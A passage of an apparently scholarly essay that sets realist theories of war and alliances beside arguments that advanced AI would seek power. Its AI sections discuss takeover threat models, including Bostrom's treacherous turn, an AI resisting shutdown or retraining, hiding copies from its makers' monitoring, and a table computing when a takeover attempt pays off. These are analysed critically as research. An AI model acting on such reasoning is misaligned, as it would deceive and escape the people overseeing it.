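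Much depends on what counts as domination. The editors classed a system as hierarchical if one state had military and political control over most of it, even if strong outsiders remained, as Parthia did beyond Rome's frontier. A stricter definition would reclassify some systems as balanced, but it would not change the fact that Rome absorbed other states. In China, the state of Qin similarly conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BCE. China later split for long periods, so Oxford University Press overstates the matter when it describes the old struggle between states as never returning, but new dynasties did keep reuniting the country.

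Chinese dominance over the wider region also rested on more than force. With a few exceptions, Chinese rulers did not try to conquer Korea, Vietnam or Japan, and exchanges of gifts and tribute gave the neighbours a recognised place in the regional order. Constructivists can explain this more easily than Waltz can.

Geography seems to matter too. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared alliances over the last five centuries. European states often formed coalitions against a state that threatened to dominate the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. When one state held more naval power, fewer and smaller coalitions formed against it, and more states allied with it. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking other great powers' territory. This may help explain why no rival military alliance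 formed against the United States after the Cold War, which Waltz called "unnatural".

Nexon reviewed four books on the balance of power in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) and concluded that the evidence is strongly against treating balance as the normal condition of international relations. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), Nexon added that a weak version of the theory might survive, but only by separating what Waltz thought states do from what he thought would result.

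This weakens the objection to Mearsheimer that bids for domination usually fail. The five attempts he discusses all come from the modern state system, which has been unusually hard to dominate. Over a longer stretch of history, a government could be less sure that other states would stop a conqueror, whether the conqueror was a rival or itself.

### Arms races and war

Some realists hold that a state can keep the peace by being too strong to attack, but the security dilemma implies that arming may make war more likely. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, Wallace estimated how fast the two countries' military spending had been growing, multiplied the two rates, and treated a high product as an arms race. Disputes that followed an arms race almost always ended in war, and the others almost never did.

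Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to reproduce this and could not. One problem was that Wallace had multiplied the two countries' growth rates. If one country's spending grows by 40 per cent and the other's by 2 per cent, the product is 80, almost the same as when both grow by 9 per cent, although only the second pair is racing. Another problem was that Wallace had split the world wars into many separate pairs of enemies, so a few events supplied most of the wars. Diehl recoded the disputes and found only a small difference. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then ran the test with several measures of arms races and several sets of disputes. The link was positive and significant in each, and removing the world war pairs changed little. The last row of the table gives one of these tests, which used Diehl's measure.

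| | Disputes with an arms race that ended in war | Disputes without one that ended in war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If the disputes were independent of each other, chance would produce a gap like Diehl's about three times in ten, and one like Sample's about once in 3,000. The danger of war after an arms race is real but far smaller than Wallace thought, since nearly three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race in Sample's test did not end in war.

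These studies look only at disputes, which means that deterrence has already failed in every case they examine. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals that do not arm have 20 disputes, 2 of which become wars, and that 100 pairs that do arm have 8 disputes, 2 of which become wars. A researcher who counted only disputes would see the share that become wars rise from 10 to 25 per cent, although arming had prevented 12 disputes and caused no wars. To correct this flaw, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races among rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, but only 13 of the 79 wars in that period followed an arms race.

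This still doesn't settle whether arms races cause war. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl 1998) calls for tests that could show whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Two countries that both claim a province, for example, may arm and fight because of that dispute, and might have fought even without arming. *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (Sample 1998) proposes a mechanism closer to constructivism, in which leaders steeped in realist ideas read a rival's build-up as a threat and choose policies accordingly, which raises the chance of war. If so, the realist prediction comes true partly because leaders believe it.

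The economists Benmelech and Monteiro found that even sharp increases in military spending bring only modest gains in deterrence. This gives some support, though not much, to the view that arms bring peace. The finding is an average, so it is a poor guide to what arming would do for a country whose neighbour is already preparing to invade.

### Trade, democracy and shared organisations

Kaufman and colleagues left liberal institutionalism out of their tests because they found no important international organisations in the ancient world. The main evidence on that theory covers little more than the last century. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal took pairs of states in each year from the 1880s to 1992 and asked which pairs had a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force. After allowing for distance, alliances and relative power, they found that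 pairs were less likely to have a dispute when both states were democracies, when trade made up a larger share of their economies, and when they belonged to more of the same international organisations. Realist factors mattered too, as a pair in which one state was much stronger than the other was less likely to have a dispute than an evenly matched pair.

Of the three liberal factors, only shared membership in intergovernmental organisations tests institutionalism directly, and the evidence for its effect was the weakest. Russett and Oneal's count gave a fisheries commission the same weight as NATO. *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom, 2004) separated organisations by type and found that those with a security mandate and more developed institutions did more to reduce disputes, which is roughly what Keohane's theory implies.

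Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon (2001) raised a harder problem in *Dirty Pool*. Pairs of states, such as France and Germany or India and Pakistan, differ from each other in many ways that no data set records. When they compared each pair only with itself at other times, the effect of democracy disappeared. Oneal and Russett replied that this method discards every pair that never had a dispute, and with them most of the pairs and much of the evidence for peace. They also found that the effect returned when they extended the data back to the nineteenth century.

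A later test supports liberals on democracy. Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that an unmeasured cause could explain away the whole association between democracy and peace only if it were 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. Such a cause is unlikely, but the result doesn't establish why democracies avoid fighting each other. Constructivists can claim it as easily as liberals can, because democracies may simply regard one another as friends.

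### Whether treaties change what states do

States obey most of their treaties most of the time. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that this may be little evidence that treaties change what states do. A speed limit of 70 can get perfect compliance on a road where nobody drives faster than 60. They thought many treaties require only small changes from what states would have done anyway, and that treaties requiring larger changes need stronger enforcement.

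The best-known test concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, which forbids members that accept it to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that the Fund encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before accepting, so those that accepted were already able and willing to comply. Once von Stein allowed for this, the effect of accepting shrank sharply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) then compared governments that had accepted with similar ones that had not, and again found that acceptance made a difference. The estimated size of the effect depends on how well researchers can measure a government's willingness to comply before it accepts, which they can never do completely.

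The most important security case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated and left. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) adjusted for the preferences that lead countries to join and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

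Realists can point out that American power helped stop nuclear programmes. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up nuclear weapons work by threatening to withdraw the protection both relied on. Both belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so membership alone had not been enough to stop the work. But the treaty made it easier for Washington to object, and inspections made secret work harder to hide. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large undeclared programme, and governments widened the inspectors' powers in response. The treaty seems to work best where somebody can detect a breach early and a powerful state is willing to act on it.

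### Conquest after 1945

Constructivists often cite the decline of conquest. Mark Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, found that about 80 per cent of territorial wars between the mid-seventeenth century and 1945 ended with land changing hands, but only about 30 per cent of those after 1945. He thought governments had come to regard taking territory by force as illegitimate, though he also thought fear of major war contributed to the decline.

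Dan Altman (2020) revised this history in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm*. Using a fuller list of conquest attempts, he found that attempts to conquer whole states had indeed become rare, but seizures of small areas remained common. Governments increasingly picked places with few people and no garrison, took them quickly and hoped that the owner would not fight. If governments objected to conquest as such, small seizures should have declined as well. Altman concluded that they hold back mainly because of the risk of war. This is closer to realism, although a shared expectation that states will resist large invasions may be partly why such invasions are so risky.

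### Nuclear weapons

No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since 1945. A simple realist explanation is mutual assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Craig (2025), in *The normative problem of nuclear war*, argues that this explanation poses a problem for both Waltz's and Mearsheimer's theories.

Waltz first argued that anarchy would eventually bring another major war, whatever people wanted. After 1980 he argued that nuclear weapons had made such a war avoidable, because any leader could see that it would be a catastrophe. He favoured letting more countries have them, including Iran. But this argument relies on the good sense of leaders, whereas his theory had explained war by the system around them. The political scientist Scott Sagan objected that more nuclear states would also mean more chances of an accident, and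 Craig adds that it would take only one exception to Waltz's prediction to cause a catastrophe.

Mearsheimer has the opposite problem. If great powers seek domination and will risk war for it, they should look for a way out of nuclear stalemate. He sometimes writes that nuclear war remains thinkable and that states are rational to seek nuclear superiority, but he has also said that nobody in their right mind would start a war that might become nuclear. Craig thinks Mearsheimer cannot rely fully on the second view, because great powers would then have a kind of safety that doesn't depend on being stronger than everyone else. Offensive realism would also be impossible to confirm, since the powers would either stay cautious forever or destroy the world.

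In 1991 the Soviet Union had the world's largest army and a huge nuclear arsenal, yet its leaders gave up eastern Europe and the contest with the United States without a war. Mearsheimer argues that they did so because they saw their economy falling behind. Craig replies that in Mearsheimer's theory economic strength matters only because it supports military strength, which the Soviet Union still had. Craig thinks nuclear weapons explain the surrender better, because war would have been suicidal and a weaker Russia with a secure arsenal had no need to fear conquest. This explains why surrender was safe, but it explains less well why Soviet leaders chose it over holding on. Constructivists explain that choice by the leaders' changed ideas about the West.

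The long peace may also be due to chance rather than to the causes that realist and other theories propose. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, Aaron Clauset (2018) modelled wars since 1823 and calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from earlier fluctuations.

Deterrence also can't explain why nuclear states have not used nuclear weapons against enemies that had none to strike back with. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald examined American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. She found that officials increasingly saw nuclear weapons as illegitimate, and so did not treat them as ordinary weapons even where using them might have helped. Officials also worried about a lack of good targets, angering allies and setting a precedent, so these cases don't show how much the taboo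 mattered on its own.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether the American public shared the nuclear taboo. They asked people to imagine a war in which the United States could either lose an estimated 20,000 soldiers in a march on Tehran or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb. When the expected death toll was 2 million civilians, 48 per cent still did. People may answer differently in a survey than in a real war, and presidents hear from generals, lawyers and allies as well as voters. But the results suggest that if a taboo restrains American leaders, it does so mainly through officials and institutions, with much less public support than Tannenwald's account had led many scholars to expect.

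### The war in Ukraine

Many people saw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as evidence for realism. In the early 1990s Mearsheimer had argued that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave them up, and in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum Russia promised to respect its borders. No authority could enforce the promise, and Russia broke it in 2014 and again in 2022. Heavy European purchases of Russian gas did not prevent the war either.

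It is less clear which kind of realism the war supports. Mearsheimer blames the prospect of Ukraine joining NATO, which he thinks frightened Moscow. Craig, following the political scientist Paul Poast, points out that this is a defensive realist's explanation. An offensive realist should expect Russia to try to dominate its region whatever NATO does, and should expect the United States to welcome a chance to defeat Russia. Mearsheimer instead reasoned from the worst case and urged Washington not to corner Russia. He compared the nuclear risk to a gun with a hundred chambers and five bullets, and said that even a 5 per cent chance called for great caution.

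The invasion also seems to have made Russia less powerful. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025), questions whether a government that wrecks its army to slowly capture ruined farmland is maximising its power. A realist can fairly answer that Russian leaders expected a quick victory and that rational people make mistakes. But if a theory counts both successful and ruinous expansion as rational, its defenders need independent evidence of what the leaders expected.

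Other states responded much as realists would predict. European governments raised military spending, Finland joined NATO in 2023, and Sweden followed in 2024. Yet both countries had stayed outside the alliance throughout the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was far stronger than Russia is now. Their estimate of Russia's intentions had changed. Stephen Walt's version of realism, in which states balance against threats and not just power, fits this better than Waltz's.

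The norm against conquest weakened but did not disappear. In October 2022, 143 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions, and 5 voted against. In February 2025, a resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity passed with only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it. Russia made nuclear threats but did not use nuclear weapons when its army retreated from Kharkiv and Kherson in 2022. Fear of Western retaliation, the disapproval of China and India, and doubts about military usefulness could each explain this restraint, so the episode does not show whether deterrence or taboo was responsible.

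### Which predictions have held up

Realists have been most reliable in predicting how states respond to a strong neighbour that has shown it is dangerous. Threatened states arm, look for allies and put little faith in promises that nobody will enforce. Coalitions have stopped such neighbours mainly on land, when several strong states saw the same danger and could act together. Conquerors that could divide their neighbours and draw soldiers and taxes from each new territory often went on to dominate them, as Rome and Qin did. Offensive realism fits those ancient empires better than it fits great powers with secure nuclear arsenals, which have competed hard but avoided fighting each other directly on a large scale.

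Institutions have moderately changed states' behaviour, mainly where inspectors can detect a breach, the victims can survive it, and someone is prepared to respond. They have done much less to restrain a great power that wants something badly and expects to win quickly. The evidence on democracy is stronger than that on institutions, but it concerns a different liberal theory and offers little guidance about rivals with different forms of government.

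Constructivists best explain cases in which states of similar strength receive very different treatment, as when Finland reassessed a weaker Russia or when China's neighbours accepted its leadership. Their theory is worse at predicting when a government will break a norm. The norms against conquest and nuclear use have usually discouraged the same actions as fear of war, and the small land seizures that Altman counted suggest that the norm against conquest restrains governments much less where that fear is weak.

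## The first arguments that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, 2003 to 2014

Schweller thought realists had to assume some states want more than security. In the early 2000s a few writers on AI argued that almost any goal would lead a capable machine to seek more than security, because power helps with nearly everything. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence whose overriding goal is to make paperclips. It has no hostility toward people, but it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

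### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned examples like this into a general argument. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he described four drives, towards efficiency, self-preservation, resources and creativity, and warned that the drive for resources promotes "rapid physical expansion and imperialism". His better-known statement of the argument is *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008. By a drive he means a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it.

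In the talk that went with the paper, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro applied the argument to a robot whose only goal is to win chess games:

1. The robot takes whatever actions it expects to win the most games.
2. If it can rewrite its own software, improving it is one of the best things it can do, since each improvement helps in every later game.
3. While improving itself, it removes inconsistencies from its preferences, because they waste resources. An agent that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles for ever. According to a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann, an agent that avoids all such losses acts as if it were maximising expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.
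4. It guards its goal against changes. A version of itself that also cared about checkers would play less chess.
5. It resists attempts to switch it off, because a robot that is off wins no games.
6. It acquires computers, money and energy, since they help it win, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Step 3 is weaker than the rest. Bostrom later pointed out that an agent loses little from a few inconsistencies if nobody exploits them, and that removing them takes effort. But the last two steps don't require perfect consistency, because a chess-playing robot that plans only moderately well can still work out that it has to be running to play.

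Omohundro thought this outcome could be avoided. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he compared the robot to a human sociopath and noted that laws and police usually keep sociopaths from doing harm. He proposed giving AI systems cooperative goals and building a legal system for them. In a 2007 talk at Stanford, he had suggested that AIs could monitor one another under a constitution, because people would be too slow. This arrangement is closer to Keohane's institutions than to a world government, since the members would enforce the rules themselves.

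### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) split the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help achieve so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The five he named are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and getting more resources.

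Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observed that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An AI might similarly preserve itself because its goal requires it, without feeling any urge to survive.

On his account, an AI system would put keeping its goal ahead of survival. Software can copy itself, so a system may have no reason to avoid the deletion of one copy if another carries on with the same goal. It has more reason to avoid retraining, which its makers might consider routine maintenance, because retraining might leave it running but with a different goal.

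Bostrom thought it "entirely unwarranted" to expect that an AI with no rivals would stop once it had enough. As technology improves, collecting extra resources takes so little effort that even a tiny benefit justifies it. By launching a single spacecraft that could build copies of itself, an AI might eventually settle much of the observable universe. Even an AI whose goal was to have exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had counted correctly, as long as it gave up nothing that mattered to its goal.

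Bostrom was most confident that a superintelligence would expand if it had no rivals. Agents with rivals of similar strength might find that expansion would take too many resources, or that others had already taken what they wanted, and he wrote that the strategic considerations were not yet fully understood. This almost reverses Mearsheimer's reasoning, in which great powers expand because they have rivals.

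### From a technological lead to control of the world

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) had already described where such expansion might end. He defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone had reason to enforce. He thought that life originating on Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. A good singleton could end arms races, but a bad one would be worse than any bad state because there would be no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

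His book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas into an argument about takeover. The first superintelligence might improve so fast that it gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. It could then form a singleton. The orthogonality thesis implies that its goals might have nothing to do with human welfare, and the convergence thesis implies that it would probably want resources that people need.

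Until then, the AI would do best by cooperating. Bostrom called its later switch away from cooperation a "treacherous turn". Under Kydd's theory of costly signals, the makers can learn very little from good behaviour under supervision, because a power-seeking AI that expected punishment would behave just as well.

In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, readers argued about the size of the lead. One cited Cortés and Pizarro as precedents, since each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and many local allies contributed much to these conquests. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans.

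The group also discussed an estimate that a project with a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that even that increase would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He thought governments would be more likely to seize such a firm's assets by force than the firm would be to steal everyone else's. Even a company far ahead in technology can have its computers on territory that someone else's army controls.

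The United States had a large lead over other states from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not use them to take over the world. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on the fifth chapter of Bostrom's book, attributes this to "quintessentially human considerations" that an AI might lack. One is dislike of risk. A commenter in Grace's group thought that American leaders would have refused an even chance of world dominance or destruction, whereas an AI that cared only about the average result might accept it. Another commenter doubted that the Americans could have won, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. If that is right, the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage, and its restraint is weak evidence of what a party with one would do.

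### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the argument to a wide public with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that the problem is indifference, not malice. Another part, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, describes human extinction as "a side effect" of an AI's pursuit of something we would find pointless. MIRI's own summary, *The Problem*, explains how an AI could resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who tries to switch it off is an obstacle to that goal, just as a wall or a person in its path would be.

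Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on rivals than Omohundro had. Their AI would prefer that people not build a second superintelligence, because it might have to share the universe with the second one or lose to it. The AI doesn't control when people will build one, so it may have to act before it is ready. Realists say much the same of states that start preventive wars, which would rather fight now than face a stronger opponent later. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a group of superintelligences that had divided resources among themselves would want to keep newcomers out. This is their answer to people who hope that several superintelligences would keep each other in check.

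### Comparison with Mearsheimer's assumptions

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is mainly about competition between the United States and China, but it also says that several reasons for expecting advanced AI to pursue power resemble arguments in neorealism. One of its examples is that AI systems that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, much as Waltz thought that states that neglect their defence may not last. The resemblance is weaker between the premises of the takeover argument and Mearsheimer's five assumptions.

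| Mearsheimer on states | The takeover argument on an AI and its makers |
|---|---|
| Nobody can enforce agreements between them | Irrelevant while the makers can switch the AI off; relevant once it might escape or overpower them |
| Each can attack the others | At first only the makers can do serious harm, and the AI has to acquire the means |
| None can be sure what the others intend | The makers can't be sure of the AI's goals, but the AI may know very well that they would retrain it |
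| Each wants to survive (assumed) | The AI wants to keep running because its goal requires it (derived) |
| Each calculates how to reach its ends | The same, but more depends on it, since the wish to survive and the wish for power both follow from it |

An AI that its makers can switch off is like a subject under an absolute ruler. It has a commitment problem, because nobody can make its makers keep their promises to it. But they can enforce their commands, so the AI gains nothing by defying them. Its position starts to resemble that of a state only when it has some chance of escaping their control.

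The takeover argument also assumes that more resources would always serve the AI's goal, and that this goal gives too little weight to what people want. Mearsheimer's argument doesn't need such a premise about goals, because his states can end up fighting even if they are all satisfied with the world as it is.

A singleton corresponds roughly to a hegemon, a state that dominates all the others in its system. But Mearsheimer's hegemons dominate only their own region, whereas a singleton covers the whole world. Bostrom also thought that surveillance and other technology might make a singleton permanent. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive lead in AI could replace anarchy with hierarchy, and that an AI that escaped control might end up at the top of that hierarchy.

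### Fear and appetite

In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom gave two reasons why an AI might turn on people: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Realism applies very differently to these two motives.

Fear between an AI and its makers creates a security dilemma. The makers, unsure of their AI's goals, install better monitoring and a faster off switch. That makes the AI less likely to reach its goal, so it hides a copy of itself. If the makers find the copy, they have good reason to tighten control further. Rendall and colleagues point out that both sides might then have an incentive to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. Omohundro's chess robot at first resists being switched off, then wants to stop the roboticist permanently, but only because it believes the roboticist will keep trying to switch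 it off.

An AI that wants resources could seek power without fearing anyone. The paperclip maker would use people's planet even if they posed no threat to it, just as a logging company cuts down a forest that poses no threat. In the terms used for states, an AI driven only by fear is a security-seeker, and one with an appetite for resources is a power-seeker. The power-seeking AI wants power as a means, while Morgenthau's statesman values it for its own sake, but this difference would matter little to those around the AI.

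A simple calculation shows how much difference the two motives make. Suppose that an AI gets 10 points towards its goal if it works quietly and its makers leave it running. It gets nothing if they switch it off, or if it attempts a takeover and fails. The calculation represents fear as a 30 per cent chance that the makers will switch the AI off, and appetite as 90 extra points for a successful takeover, because the AI can then use everyone's resources.

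| Motive | Expected points from working quietly | Points from a successful takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | No chance is enough |
| Fear only | 7 | 10 | More than 70% |
| Appetite only | 10 | 100 | More than 10% |
| Both | 7 | 100 | More than 7% |

If the makers could convince the AI that they would never switch it off or retrain it, the problem in the second row would disappear. In the last row, the chance of success that makes a takeover worth attempting would rise only from 7 to 10 per cent. Reassurance, inspections and binding promises are the usual remedies for a security dilemma, but they do little about an AI that would want to take over even if it felt safe. For that, the makers have to change what the AI wants, make a takeover less likely to succeed, or offer the AI more for cooperating.

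An AI driven to acquire resources is like Wendt's predator state, whose aggression has internal causes, so constructivists can accept that such an AI is dangerous without giving up their view of anarchy.

### What is left when each premise is removed

If the AI could be certain that its makers meant it no harm, it would no longer fear them, just as Mearsheimer's states would no longer fear each other if they could be certain of each other's good intentions. But it would still want resources to pursue its goal. If it were certain that its makers meant to switch it off, it would still resist, because its interests would conflict with theirs in a way that better information could not resolve.

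Anarchy is harder to remove from the argument. If an authority could protect the AI from arbitrary shutdown and punish it for theft, the AI would have no cause for fear. It would still have a use for other people's resources, but an attempt to take them would probably fail. The motive to take resources therefore doesn't depend on anarchy, but a successful takeover requires that nobody be able to stop it. States in Mearsheimer's theory start out with no authority above them that could do so, whereas the AI in the takeover argument reaches that position by becoming stronger than everyone who could restrain it.

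If humans could not harm an AI, it would have no reason to seek power out of fear, but it might still seek power to gain resources. Removing the AI's ability to harm or evade humans would prevent a takeover whatever its motives.

A wish to survive matters less for an AI than for a state. An AI that didn't care about its own survival would still achieve more of its goal if some system with the same goal kept running and had ample resources. Its reasons to keep such a system running and to gather resources weaken only if the goal doesn't depend on what happens later, as when a system has to answer one question and is then finished.

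Very little of the argument applies to an AI that doesn't plan. A system that only reacts to each request, and never considers what would help it later, has no reason to guard its off switch or to collect computers. Mearsheimer also assumes that states calculate, but he treats their wish to survive as a separate assumption.

Finally, suppose that the AI's goal is modest, or that it cares about people enough. Appetite then no longer gives it a reason to seek power, though Bostrom worried that such an AI might still want more resources to keep recounting its 32 paperclips. Fear can still give it a reason, because even an AI with a modest goal may expect its makers to replace that goal. This case most resembles Mearsheimer's tragedy, since neither side wants anything that the other couldn't spare.

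The argument from fear requires nearly all of Mearsheimer's assumptions. The argument from appetite requires an AI that plans, has a goal that conflicts with human interests, and has enough power to succeed. Historical evidence that anarchy need not lead to conflict weakens the argument from fear but has little effect on the argument from appetite.

### Where the likeness comes from

Omohundro and Bostrom may have borrowed from realism, the two traditions may have a common source, or people who think about goals and power may reach similar conclusions independently.

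There is little documentary evidence that these arguments borrowed from realism. Omohundro credits von Neumann's work on the foundations of economics. *The Superintelligent Will* lists 22 works, mostly on philosophy, AI and psychology, and none on international relations. *What is a Singleton?* lists five, the closest to that field being a conference paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. By 2014 Bostrom was drawing examples from the early Cold War, but he had published his argument's main premises two years earlier. An explicit connection came later, in a 2019 chapter by Maurizio Tinnirello that applies offensive realism to AI and global hegemony, which Rendall and colleagues cite. Missing citations can't rule out influence, since anyone who grew up during the Cold War could have picked up the outline of realist thinking from newspapers.

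The case for a common source is better, though incomplete. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave three main causes of quarrel where no common power keeps people in awe: competition, or appetite, which makes them attack for gain; diffidence, or fear, which makes them attack for safety; and glory. Realists often claim Hobbes as an ancestor, but *The Superintelligent Will* discusses Hume, not Hobbes. Von Neumann is a more definite link, because he helped found both the theory of expected utility that Omohundro used and the game theory from which Jervis took his two games. Omohundro also credits Carl Shulman with the point that an AI might deter others by adopting a taste for revenge and letting them see it, so that they would believe its threats.

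This shared background explains why both literatures describe parties that calculate how to achieve fixed goals. It doesn't explain the argument from appetite, which involves only one agent and no strategic interaction. That argument resembles realism mostly in its conclusion, and independent reasoning seems enough to explain the resemblance.

In 2016 the programmer Maciej Ceglowski called Bostrom's list of convergent goals a "quasi-sociopathic checklist" that believers in AI in Silicon Valley seemed to be following themselves, as Carlsmith (2022) recounts in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He may well be right that people imagine machines in their own image. That would help explain why they find the argument persuasive, but it doesn't settle whether a chess robot has reason to avoid being switched off.

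### The reply from superior power

Defenders of the takeover argument can say that its origins don't matter, because it needs no theory of how states behave if the gap in power between AI and humans is large enough. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill. The flooding doesn't result from fear of the ants, uncertainty about their intentions, or a failed agreement with them.

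Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives this reply some support. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but notes that without knowing what an agent wants, we often can't tell which of two options, such as controlling a bank or controlling a laboratory, would give it more power. He concludes that the claim predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the case that worries Bostrom.

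An AI much more powerful than humans would still need a motive to take over. People flood some anthills and spend money protecting other species, depending on what they care about, so the argument still needs its premise about goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the later mathematical theorems establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support the takeover argument. The gap in power may also not be large enough. According to a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one question they leave unsettled is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

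The reply also applies only once the gap exists. An AI that gains its abilities over months or years would, for some of that time, be strong enough to alarm its makers but still weak enough for them to stop it. During that period each side would have to guess what the other will do, without being able to rely on its promises.

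## Attempts to prove that AIs will seek power, and the objections, 2015 to 2026

Omohundro and Bostrom used mostly examples to argue that AIs would seek power, and critics replied that people who feared such AIs were imagining them as human. Starting in 2015, several researchers tried to settle the question with mathematics.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made one of the earliest attempts, described in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Their agent manages a universe of separate regions and decides in each round where to spend its resources. It doesn't mind draining a region whose condition it doesn't care about, and it prefers to do so if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. This is the argument from appetite in mathematical form, with one decision-maker and no rivals. It leaves the main question open, because an agent that cares about the people in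 a region will drain that region only if it cares more about something else.

### Power as an average over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They worked with Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent picks an action that moves it to another state, and it receives a reward that depends on its current state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's, like *w* in the repeated games.

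Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and each possible set of rewards stands for one goal. For every goal, they work out how much an agent in state *s* could collect if it acted perfectly, and then they take the average:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, with later steps discounted. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front converts a total over all future steps into an amount per step.

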